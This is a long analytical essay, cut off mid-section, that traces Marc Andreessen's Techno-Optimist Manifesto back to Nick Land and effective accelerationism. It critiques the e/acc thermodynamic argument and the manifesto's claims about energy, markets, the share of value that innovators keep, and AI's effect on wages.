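# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and its use of effective accelerationism

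## Nick Land, e/acc and Andreessen before October 2023

The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is an essay of about 5,200 words that Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies, many of them in AI. The manifesto presents technology and free markets as the main source of human welfare. It also endorses accelerationism, a family of views which hold that people should speed up the joint development of capitalism and technology, or that this development will speed up regardless of what people do. Andreessen took the word from the English philosopher Nick Land and from a 2022 internet movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement also borrowed from Land, though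 its mood is nearly the opposite of his.

### Land's techno-capital

In the 1990s Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the theory of self-regulating systems. In *Meltdown* (1994), he describes modern history as a takeover in which ocean navigation, Renaissance habits of calculation and a boom in trade combine, and a "technocapital singularity" takes hold of the Earth. The text reads more like a cyberpunk novel than an argument, but it does describe a mechanism. Wages are a cost to firms and machines reduce that cost, so competition pushes each firm to replace human labour with machines. This includes the work of calculating and predicting, so eventually "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". Human beings are then "a problem, drag", and Land predicts that "[n]othing human makes it out of the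 near-future". He sees government as a rearguard defence, which he calls the Human Security System.

Land's later essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), is calmer and easier to follow. It starts by distinguishing negative from positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to a set temperature. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land claims that capitalism is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce pays for industry, industry produces more to sell, and each round starts from a higher level than the last. He calls the circuit nihilistic because it serves no purpose outside itself: "It grows in order to grow." He describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master".

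Land thinks capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, one that has so far run on human brains. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* gives the clearest account of this view and draws attention to what Land calls means-ends reversal. People accumulate tools and money to get other things, and over time accumulation becomes the purpose that everything else serves. When the essay's author once told Land that the system should keep serving human purposes, Land politely called this monkey socialism.

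In the 2017 essay, Land dismisses left-wing accelerationists, who wanted to keep the technology and drop capitalism, on the ground that anything able to keep speeding society up "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that rule, a socialist economy that sped society up more than any market economy would count as capital. Because no event could prove Land wrong, his claim is closer to a definition than a finding about the world, and is less informative than it sounds.

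Land offers very little advice. If the process works through people regardless of what they want, there is not much to recommend to them. He does write that "the only way forward is through", and he plainly enjoys the spectacle. But in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, when the philosopher Vincent Lê told him that asking "are you for this?" misses the point of the analysis, Land agreed, answering "Totally."

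### The e/acc argument from physics

E/acc began as conversations among a handful of people in Twitter's live audio rooms. Its two main founders used the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was a bit of a joke. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, many of whose members worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

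The founders described their motives in a March 2023 conversation, recorded in a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos said that thinking about the eventual heat death of the universe had led him into nihilism, and that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence had got him out. Bayeslord was worried by a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether some future invention might let a few people wreck civilisation. He took Bostrom to be recommending universal surveillance and a world government, and thought such a regime had become likelier as effective altruists gained money and influence. Bostrom's argument is more conditional than that, as he asks what it would take to stay safe if such inventions exist.

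In July 2022, Jezos and Bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points they describe as "quickly put together". Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Matter that sits in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. This is dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England, and Jezos and Bayeslord take life to have come about this way.
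2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
3. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster than things that do not, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. A creature that spots patterns can find resources within its own lifetime, without waiting for natural selection. With enough scale, consciousness follows.
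5. Individuals form larger wholes, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation, and so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. A footnote credits Land with this idea.
6. Adaptation needs variety. The authority here is a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher: the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it.
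7. Control from the top fails. Regulators see only part of a chaotic system and model it too simply, they can be corrupt, and they suppress the variety on which adaptation depends.
8. People should therefore let markets find the uses of each new technology and help the process along towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". To do so is to follow the "will of the universe".

The *Notes* state openly that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects minds to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. The *Notes* answer the fear that these successors might be clever machines with no inner life by claiming that such "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, which matters because a universe full of unconscious machinery would also satisfy the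 first three steps.

Steps 6 and 7 are the strongest part of the argument, and they hardly depend on the physics. Companies can illustrate Fisher's theorem. If half of an economy's firms grow at 2 per cent a year and half at 4, the average growth rate is 3 per cent, and it rises slowly as the faster half takes a larger share of the economy. If the two halves grow at 0 and 6 per cent instead, the average is still 3, but the variance is nine times as large, so the average rises nine times as fast. If a regulator made all firms alike, the average would stop rising. But the theorem measures growth, not social value, so a cigarette maker that expands faster than a hospital raises the average.

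Jezos granted in the March 2023 conversation that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he expected the upside to make it worthwhile. His example was the pandemic, in which China relied on one national policy while American states tried many and learned from each other. The example is an odd one because a virus crosses state lines, so one state's failure can harm the others. Selection improves a population when failures stay small enough for others to survive and copy what worked. The founders and their opponents disagree about whether failures with AI would stay that small.

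### From heat to intelligence

The more ambitious steps are the second and the fourth. The word "exponentially" has a respectable origin. The *Notes* appeal to the Jarzynski–Crooks relations, results from the late 1990s about systems pushed out of equilibrium. In one form, for a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q / kT)

where Q is the heat the system gives off along the path and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards. That is a strong statement about irreversibility. But it compares a history with the same history in reverse, and the *Notes* need a comparison between two different futures. England's own work does make such comparisons, and there dissipation is one factor among several. The energy of the end state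 counts, and so does how easily the system can get there at all. Either can outweigh the heat.

Even if the universe did favour dissipation, that would not mean it favoured intelligence. Petrol burning in a tray releases its energy faster than the same petrol in a car's engine, and requires no intelligence. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without evolving intelligence.

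Jezos and Bayeslord would answer that fires burn out when the fuel at hand is gone. Most of the free energy in the universe lies beyond the solar system, and only something that can plan and build will ever reach it. Over a long enough time, they would say, intelligence therefore wins. This is a reasonable thought about what intelligence could do if it lasts, but it is no longer a law of statistical physics, since it gives no reason to expect that intelligence will arise or survive long enough to leave Earth.

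A change of wording in the *Notes* hides some of the gap between physics and value. Near the start, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". By the time the "will of the universe" appears, civilisations are converting free energy "to utility". No step of the argument gets from entropy, a physical quantity, to utility, which is whatever somebody finds worth having.

### From is to ought

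Even if all the physics is correct, the advice in step 8 still needs a reason. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no set of facts implies, on its own, what anyone ought to do. A reader made it more bluntly in a comment under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. Nobody would find this persuasive, even though the doctor may be exactly right about the nitrogen cycle.

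Mother Jones describes e/acc's followers as believing that faster innovation is both morally good and inevitable. If it is inevitable, it does not need their help. Palladium argues that a cosmic plan nobody can alter may be none of our business, and that people might as well get on with their own lives.

I think the founders' best reply, pieced together from what they wrote and said, is to drop the idea that the universe issues orders.

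Most people already want life and intelligence to go on. The *Notes* add that a civilisation that tries to hold still is heading for "catastrophic failure", while one that keeps growing and adapting has a chance. Read this way, the physics is advice about how to achieve a goal people already have, and there is nothing fallacious about it. But the conclusion then depends on what exactly people want to preserve, and they will disagree about that. Someone who wants intelligence of any kind to spread can follow Jezos all the way to minds without bodies, while someone who wants their grandchildren to live will accept the same thermodynamics but part with him much earlier.

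Jezos and Bayeslord seem to have wanted the cosmic language to serve as a rallying point at least as much as a proof. Jezos said in March 2023 that predictions of AI doom had left talented friends of his depressed, and that he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity" to get people building again. Bayeslord added that keeping the principles short and hard to pin down had given critics less to attack. Neither remark refutes the *Notes*. According to The New Atlantis, both founders also said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord likened to reliability engineering.

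### Andreessen joins in

Andreessen was a guest in that same March 2023 conversation, less than a year after the movement's launch. Asked how he had come to accelerationism, he said he was unsure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist" and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist." He said most accelerationists of the left or right want to speed things up to break them, but he wanted more growth because he thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s. When an economy stops growing, he argued, politics turns into a fight over shares. He asked the founders whether that was e/acc, and Jezos told him he had "nailed it."

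That answer mentions neither thermodynamics nor a post-human future, and an economist who had never heard of Jeremy England or Nick Land could have given it. Jezos accepted it anyway, which suggests that the founders held their doctrine loosely when a famous investor was interested.

Later in the conversation Andreessen summarised Land's ideas, warning that he was no expert. He said that science, finance, technology and free thought came together three or four hundred years ago and growth took off, which Land would call the beginning of an intelligence explosion. On this account, a company is already a crude AI because it combines people and machines, so mankind has spent three centuries building AI "the hard way" and is now starting to build the real thing. Andreessen also described the darker side of Land's view, in which the "techno-capital machine" has its own goals, nobody can stop it,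 and mankind has become its slave. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, then gave the e/acc view that capitalism "keeps giving", and Andreessen agreed, saying "It's actually good."

In the diyhpl.us transcript, he also complained that people who obstruct progress had received the moral credit because of the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe enough. He saw AI safety advocates' wish to steer development from San Francisco or Oxford as "the communist impulse", a small educated class planning for everyone else. This was the part of e/acc that best fitted what he already believed.

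A few days later, on 11 March, he recommended Torenberg's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode with Jezos and Bayeslord, on Twitter and called having such material for free "a gift". In June he published a long essay defending AI.

Andreessen discussed the physics behind e/acc in an interview with James Ellis, host of the philosophy podcast Hermitix. a16z reposted it on 22 August 2025 as The a16z Show's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025). About six minutes of the episode are spent explaining e/acc, and nearly six more are on "Thermodynamics, Life, and Human Progress". The repost gives no recording date, but the title of an early chapter on superconductors suggests the summer of 2023, when a Korean team's claim to have made a room-temperature superconductor, LK-99, briefly excited the technology world. If that is right, Andreessen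 was discussing the thermodynamic case for e/acc a few months before he published the manifesto, though a chapter title is weak evidence for a date.

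## What the manifesto says and how it changes e/acc

Almost none of this physics appears in the essay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues mostly from economics, in fifteen short parts whose sentences often begin "We believe". He opens by complaining that people have been lied to about technology. After making his economic case, he sets out a creed of personal virtues, lists enemies and invites readers to join. Instead of footnotes, he lists 56 "patron saints" and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist too.

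### The central loop

Andreessen starts with the claim that everything good depends on growth. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He sets the first two aside because populations in developed societies are shrinking and the use of natural resources has physical and political limits. That leaves technology as the only lasting source, by which he means new knowledge and tools that let people make more with less.

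Markets then determine which technologies spread. When people want more of something than they can get, its price rises, which draws in entrepreneurs until supply grows and the price comes down. Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers and that no central planner could collect it. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". In his account, it selects among ideas as natural selection does among animals, and the productive ideas win and combine into better ones.

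Falling prices lead to another round of production. Suppose a household spends $100 a week on food, and better machinery brings the price of the same food down to $80. The household now has an extra $20 a week, which is as good as a raise. Andreessen assumes that human wants never run out, so he expects somebody to find a new product to sell for that $20, then hire people and buy machines to make it. He calls this cycle the techno-capital machine and thinks it has been running for hundreds of years.

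Andreessen sees intelligence and energy as the two main inputs to abundance. Clever people and machines find better ways to produce energy, and cheap energy runs more machines. He wants to drive both "to infinity", at which point physical goods would become as cheap as pencils. Such abundance could support far more people, whose ideas would add to the supply of intelligence. Here he follows the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they have ideas.

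Andreessen writes that the world's population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion, about six times what it is now. He also says that everyone should rise to the level of energy consumption that "we" have, and that consumption should then increase 1,000-fold. He gives no date for either.

The energy target shows what he lost by leaving out the thermodynamics. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The average American uses about 9.5 kilowatts, counting industry and transport. For today's 8 billion people, the target therefore comes to

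8 billion × 9.5 kilowatts × 1,000 = 76,000 terawatts

which is around 60 per cent of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The planet would have to warm by something like 30°C to shed that much extra heat. With 50 billion people, the heat would be nearly four times what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Andreessen's answer to environmental worries is nuclear power, but a reactor heats the planet even if it emits no carbon dioxide. He could reply that people would use most of the energy in space, where he expects many of them to live. He attaches no such condition to the target.

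Andreessen expects abundance to lead to more people, but he also dismissed population as a source of growth because developed societies are shrinking. Those societies are the most abundant that have ever existed, so abundance has so far gone with fewer children. He adds that the total human population "may already be shrinking", though in 2023 it was growing by roughly 70 million a year. Simon may still be right that more people would have more ideas, but people would need a reason other than abundance to have more children.

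### What he kept from e/acc

The manifesto never uses the word "e/acc". The Twitter handles of e/acc's founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first in its list of patron saints, but only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters. Nick Land comes much further down. About a third of the names are economists, and one, John Galt, is a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Andreessen endorses "accelerationism" and honours the founders, but he does not claim to speak for them. Nicholas Low, a Nietzsche scholar, overstates this at the start of *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), an essay in The Point, when he writes that Andreessen proclaimed himself a de facto spokesman for e/acc.

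The founders' 2022 *Notes* and the manifesto compare as follows.

| | e/acc's *Notes* | The manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | A form of intelligence | A form of intelligence |
| Variety | Adaptation depends on it | "Embracing variance" is a virtue |
| Central control | Fails, because regulators model a chaotic system too simply | Fails, because planners lack local knowledge |
| Energy | Life exists to capture and use more of it | More of it makes people better off |
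| Space | Intelligence spreads to the stars | Our descendants live there |
| Reason to accelerate | The "will of the universe" | Human welfare |
| Who inherits the future | Minds in any material | Human beings, helped by machines |
| Destination | The technocapital singularity | A spiral that rises forever |

Andreessen had heard the founders talk about the heat death of the universe in March 2023, so he probably left the physics out on purpose. He replaced the non-biological successors with a promise that people "will always be the masters of technology". Low still finds a post-human element in the text, a "cybernetic symbiosis" between human and artificial life. Andreessen does write of people and machines forming "cybernetic systems", but his examples are companies and networks. In a podcast interview after publication, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*,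 he gave Pethokoukis a similarly modest version, in which joining human and machine means giving drug developers and artists a better tool.

Most of this argument could rest on Hayek and Simon without e/acc. Hayek supplies the account of how markets discover information and the case against planners, and Simon supplies the idea that people's ideas overcome scarcity. The steps from technology to cheap goods would still hold if Andreessen had cut every mention of accelerationism. He nearly conceded this when he told Pethokoukis that the Clinton–Gore Democrats of the 1990s would have been fine with a lot of the manifesto. Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, traces the manifesto's opening complaint to Louis Rossetto, who co-founded Wired magazine in the same decade and is one of the manifesto's patron saints. The cultural critic Mattie Colquhoun, in *Effective Accelerationism*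 on the blog Xenogothic (2023), dismisses e/acc as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Land also draws partly on Hayek, and told Lê that "Hayek is the guy" on the subject of order that nobody designed.

The ideas of Hayek and Simon cannot explain the manifesto's energy target. A follower of Hayek would let prices determine how much energy the world uses, and would welcome better insulation that let people live well on less. Andreessen wants energy use to rise 1,000-fold, and he praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants, a national target set by a president. This makes more sense coming from e/acc, which treats using energy as close to the purpose of life. Andreessen would probably say that energy stands in for welfare because rich countries use more of it, but then the target should be welfare itself.

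E/acc also gave Andreessen a cause that people could join. Hayek mostly asks governments to interfere less, which is hard to devote one's life to. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he had "amped up the feeling" for the 22-year-old deciding whether to start a company. He said the effort would be worth it if he reached another dozen Elon Musks.

### A spiral that needs pushing

Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". A few lines later he calls for accelerationism, defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", to ensure the spiral continues forever, though a spiral that never ends would not need propelling. Near the close he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that people therefore have a duty to fight for a better one.

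These claims are consistent if "never ends" only means that growth has no built-in limit. New wants and ideas keep appearing, and the spiral rises as long as nobody blocks it. Andreessen's account of nuclear power suggests that he believes this, since he blames bad ideas for holding it back for half a century. He was even more pessimistic when Pethokoukis asked why he was confident that the next fifty years would not disappoint like the last fifty. "Well, we probably will have another 50 years", he answered, joking that this was further proof he was no utopian.

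On this reading, very little teleology is left. The manifesto contains a forecast that depends on a large condition, and an appeal to help meet that condition. It treats the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, by which technological advances speed up further advances, in the same way. Andreessen wants people to "ensure the fulfillment" of this law, so it depends on human effort, unlike the law of gravity.

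Land has more trouble reconciling inevitability with human choice because he takes inevitability more seriously than Andreessen does. In conversation with Lê, he compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything in advance and yet people's choices still seem to matter. Lê suggested that humanity is on a track it cannot leave, and that politics can only speed up the journey or slow it down. Land thought this exactly right, but called the theological puzzle "notoriously unresolved". Andreessen ends with Deutsch, which makes human agency his starting point, whereas Land would start from providence and treat agency as the part that needs explaining.

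### Land turned upside down

The sentence that credits Land has drawn the sharpest criticism. Andreessen writes that technology and markets combine into "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine", an engine of growth and abundance. The journalist Max Read replied within three weeks that this "gets Land exactly backwards", because for Land, people work for techno-capital. Read also doubts that Andreessen has read Land, because Land's term is "techno-capital", not "the techno-capital machine". Observational Epidemiology's *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023) quotes Read's piece at length.

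The complaint about wording is weak. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, uses the longer phrase himself, and Read slightly misquotes Land's most famous line. But Read is right about the meaning, and Lê agrees in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in Aeon. He compares Silicon Valley's accelerationists with the white supremacist terrorists who also use the word, and argues that neither group reflects the original philosophy. Lê says Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Around 1988 Land hoped a revolution against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, by building an intelligence that makes ours look small and temporary, which a machine that faithfully served us would not do.

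Land's recent remarks do not support Andreessen either. In an October 2025 Spectator interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, Sobchak introduces Land as one of Andreessen's patron saints. Land then says that "[t]he acceleration isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that do not apply. He adds that people "can't command the process", though they can move with it. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher". At a San Francisco party described in the article, the musician Grimes asked Land whether people could steer AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

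Land might still accept Andreessen as an ally for recommending acceleration, even if they disagree about where it leads. Land told Lê about some American communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to abolish work. He thinks they are wrong about the outcome, but he said that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother".

Andreessen's best defence is that he borrowed a term and openly rejected its anti-human reading. Later in the same part of the essay he insists that the machine "is not anti-human" and that "[i]t serves us". He knew about Land's darker view, because he had described it accurately in March 2023, and the denial would be odd unless he knew that somebody had claimed the opposite. But the denial does not mention Land, so a newcomer would think that Land had invented a cheerful theory of abundance. City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist?*,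 which is sympathetic to much of the manifesto, finds it hardly reassuring to cite "the godfather of an AI death cult".

A bigger weakness is that Andreessen gives little reason to think the machine will keep serving us. Land has a reason to expect the opposite, because competition pushes firms to replace people with machines. In Andreessen's loop, people are workers, inventors and customers. If AI took over the first two roles, people would remain only as customers, and they would need an income to buy anything. His answer relies on his claims about wages, which come from ordinary economics rather than from Land.

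### Marinetti and Nietzsche

Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases the Futurist manifesto that the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909, calling it only "a manifesto of a different time and place". Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen changes "poetry" to "technology" and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Two items later in his manifesto, Marinetti glorifies war as the world's only hygiene, and ten years after publishing it he co-wrote the founding programme of Mussolini's Fascist movement. Andreessen also lists Marinetti among his patron saints, and some critics have taken this as a political signal.

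The evidence for that is weak. The passage is about conquering the unknown, and Andreessen left out the part about war. His list also includes Bertrand Russell, who went to prison in 1918 for writing against the kind of war Marinetti had longed for, so the list is a poor guide to anyone's politics. Andreessen did keep some of Marinetti's swagger. He lists aggression among his virtues and calls humanity "the apex predator". It would have been fairer to tell readers whom he was paraphrasing.

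Andreessen gives Friedrich Nietzsche more room. He quotes at length from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* on the Last Man, who is so comfortable that he no longer wants anything difficult, and declares the Last Man the enemy. In a note on his research at Harvard, Low (2024) says he thinks modern admirers of Nietzsche have lost the humility people once felt before gods and heroes, who could do what humans could not. In his view, many people now claim the superhuman as a birthright, and Andreessen uses the same word for intelligence. Nietzsche thought that humanity's purpose was to become a "bridge to the superhuman". That would make humans a means for other beings, which puts Nietzsche closer to Land than to the idea of a machine that works for us.

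The quotation also fits badly with the rest of the essay. Nobody in the Last Man's world is poor or rich, and everyone wants the same things. Andreessen promises to make everyone rich and everything cheap, and he approvingly quotes Andy Warhol, who was delighted that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Andreessen would answer that abundance is only a means. He ranks the satisfaction of building something above wealth and fame, and he thinks abundance leaves people free to choose how to live. That is reasonable, but people with that freedom may well choose comfort.

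Andreessen's professed liberal beliefs are evidence against the darker readings. He calls technology "universalist", meaning that it makes no distinction by race, religion or sex, and he wants liberal democracies to be strong because they protect liberty and peace. Land disagrees with most of this. According to The New Yorker, he abhors democracy, and he told Sobchak that universalism is "a by-product of empire" which eventually dissolves the culture that produced it. The liberal passages are harder to reconcile with Andreessen's list of enemies. He insists that these are bad ideas, not bad people, but he treats "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as parts of one "demoralization campaign" and says the people captured by it suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for festering envy.

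### The constrained vision

Andreessen denies being a utopian and claims to hold the "constrained vision", a term from the economist Thomas Sowell's *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). In this view, people are fallible and self-interested and will stay that way, so every policy is a trade-off. In the unconstrained view, wise people can remake society and solve its problems permanently. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune the day after the manifesto appeared, rejected Andreessen's claim. The reviewer in City Journal shares the constrained vision and thinks it contradicts the manifesto's endless upward spiral, because someone who takes human imperfection seriously should expect technology to do harm as well as good.

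Pethokoukis put the charge to Andreessen, who answered with a phrase from the economist Brad DeLong, "slouching towards utopia". He said that technologists and the things they build are deeply flawed, but that the world can still improve through small changes. He agreed that all new technologies bring risks and compared AI to fire, which keeps people warm but can also be used as a weapon.

This is a good account of his method, but a person can also pursue a utopia in small steps. Sowell's distinction depends on whether one expects trade-offs, and Andreessen writes that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve. He applies the constrained vision to planners and officials but doesn't seem to apply it to engineers. If technologists are as fallible as he told Pethokoukis, some of their mistakes with powerful technology will be large. The only check in his loop is the customer,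 who usually discovers these mistakes after the product is on sale.

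## The arguments about markets and slowing AI, and the replies

Andreessen trusts customers to discipline technology partly because he thinks they receive nearly all of its benefits. He writes in the manifesto that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it creates and that the rest goes to society, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist on the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

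### Who keeps the value of an invention

Nordhaus published the estimate in a 2004 working paper, "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy". Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a firm earns from an innovation above the ordinary return on its capital. Nordhaus used figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than following individual inventions. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gain from rising productivity as profit, while the rest reached buyers through lower prices. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and reached the same broad conclusion.

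An invented example shows how the share can get so low. Suppose a new process saves $100 a year forever, and at first the inventor keeps $10 of that. Rivals then copy the process, so the inventor's takings shrink by 20 per cent a year. If money loses 5 per cent of its value for each year one has to wait for it, then

value to everyone = 100 / 0.05 = $2,000

value to the inventor = 10 / (0.05 + 0.20) = $40

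The inventor's share starts at 10 per cent but comes to 2 per cent of the total, because rivals erode the inventor's lead while the benefits continue. If they eroded it by only 5 per cent a year, the share would be 5 per cent. Nordhaus's data end before Google and Facebook became dominant, and companies like these may keep their lead for longer than a typical post-war manufacturer. Most of the value would still go to other people, so Andreessen is right about the general pattern.

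But the 98 per cent is a share of the benefits, and it leaves out harm to third parties. Leaded petrol let engines run better at little cost, and drivers shared the gain with the companies that sold it. The lead also poisoned children, and neither the price of petrol nor the sellers' profits reflected that harm. An inventor who makes $1 while giving customers $49 and costing strangers $60 has the same 50:1 ratio as one who harms nobody. Nordhaus would probably accept this point, since he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, the best-known cost that market prices omit.

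The average also doesn't show who gets the benefits. The lower price of word processors is unlikely to make up for the lost salary of a typist replaced by one. And because the average covers fifty years of American business, including both refrigerators and cigarettes, it cannot show whether a particular new technology will do more good than harm.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Andreessen argues that the typist will find other work. He writes that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology", provided the market is properly free. The idea comes from David Ricardo, whom the manifesto also lists as a patron saint. In 1817 Ricardo used it to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialize in the goods it gives up least to make.

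Imagine that an AI system and a person can both draft contracts and teach lessons, and that the AI is far better at both.

| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour | Contracts given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each lesson the AI teaches means five fewer contracts, while each lesson the person teaches means only one fewer. If the person takes over one lesson from the AI, the number of lessons stays the same and there are four more contracts. So there is a reason to employ the person, even though the AI teaches twenty times as fast.

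Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but it does not guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. Nobody will pay the person more for a lesson than a lesson from the AI would cost. If an hour of the AI's time rents for $400, its lessons cost $20 each, and the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If better chips bring the rent down to $20, a lesson costs $1, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour, even though the table has not changed and the person should still teach.

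Falling prices would help, as Andreessen says. The price of the AI's contracts drops from $4 to 20 cents, so an hour's wage still buys five of them. But the person also needs a home and food, which take land and energy, and AI does not make land. Data centres also use both, and might drive up their prices. The person could then afford as many contracts as before, but much less housing.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work no longer paid for its keep. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote for taxes, and either might give them an income. But these remedies lie outside the labour market, and Andreessen dislikes the most obvious one, a universal basic income. He compares people living on it to "zoo animals" farmed by the state.

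Ricardo himself changed his mind about machines. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* in which he concluded that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

Andreessen's second argument about wages is that a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, so technology raises wages by raising productivity. He told Pethokoukis that another employer will hire an underpaid worker for what the work is worth. This is a fair account of a competitive market, but marginal productivity is the output a firm would lose if one worker left. A warehouse full of robots may ship far more goods per employee than before, yet lose little output when an employee leaves.

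History mostly supports Andreessen over the long run, though his "300 years of history" includes some bad decades for workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later, after many of those workers had died.

Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, defended the manifesto in an essay called *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He introduced the interview by telling his readers that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. One critic had called it a "hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics". Pethokoukis replied that the passage being criticized, which says that productivity growth drives wages and creates new industries, could come from any college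 textbook. He is right about that passage, but the manifesto's guarantee of high employment at any level of technology is a much stronger claim, which most textbooks do not make.

In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that if AI can do all economically valuable work, wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's work, the same ceiling as in the example above. People might keep some jobs, but labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. The economist Noah Smith was more hopeful in a 2024 essay, where he argued that people can keep well-paid jobs as long as computing power stays scarce, because its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks. He acknowledged that governments might have to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy people need.

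Evidence from workplaces is mixed, and much of it predates AI that could carry out long tasks on its own. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady.

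Fortune (2026) describes an April 2026 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that sorts participants in the jobs debate into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited", with a16z among the excited. The three groups disagree about questions that comparative advantage does not answer: how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms will adopt it, and whether new jobs will arrive in time for the people who lose old ones.

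### Delay as a form of murder

The manifesto's most disputed lines are about people who want to slow AI down. Andreessen writes that any deceleration "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented "is a form of murder".

He defended this to Pethokoukis with an idea from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. In Bastiat's best-known example, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and onlookers console themselves that the glazier now has work. They overlook the shoes the shopkeeper would have bought with the same money. Andreessen thinks regulation has the same bias. If a new drug kills someone, newspapers report it, but nobody can name the patients who died because a drug came ten years late. He told Pethokoukis that such deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

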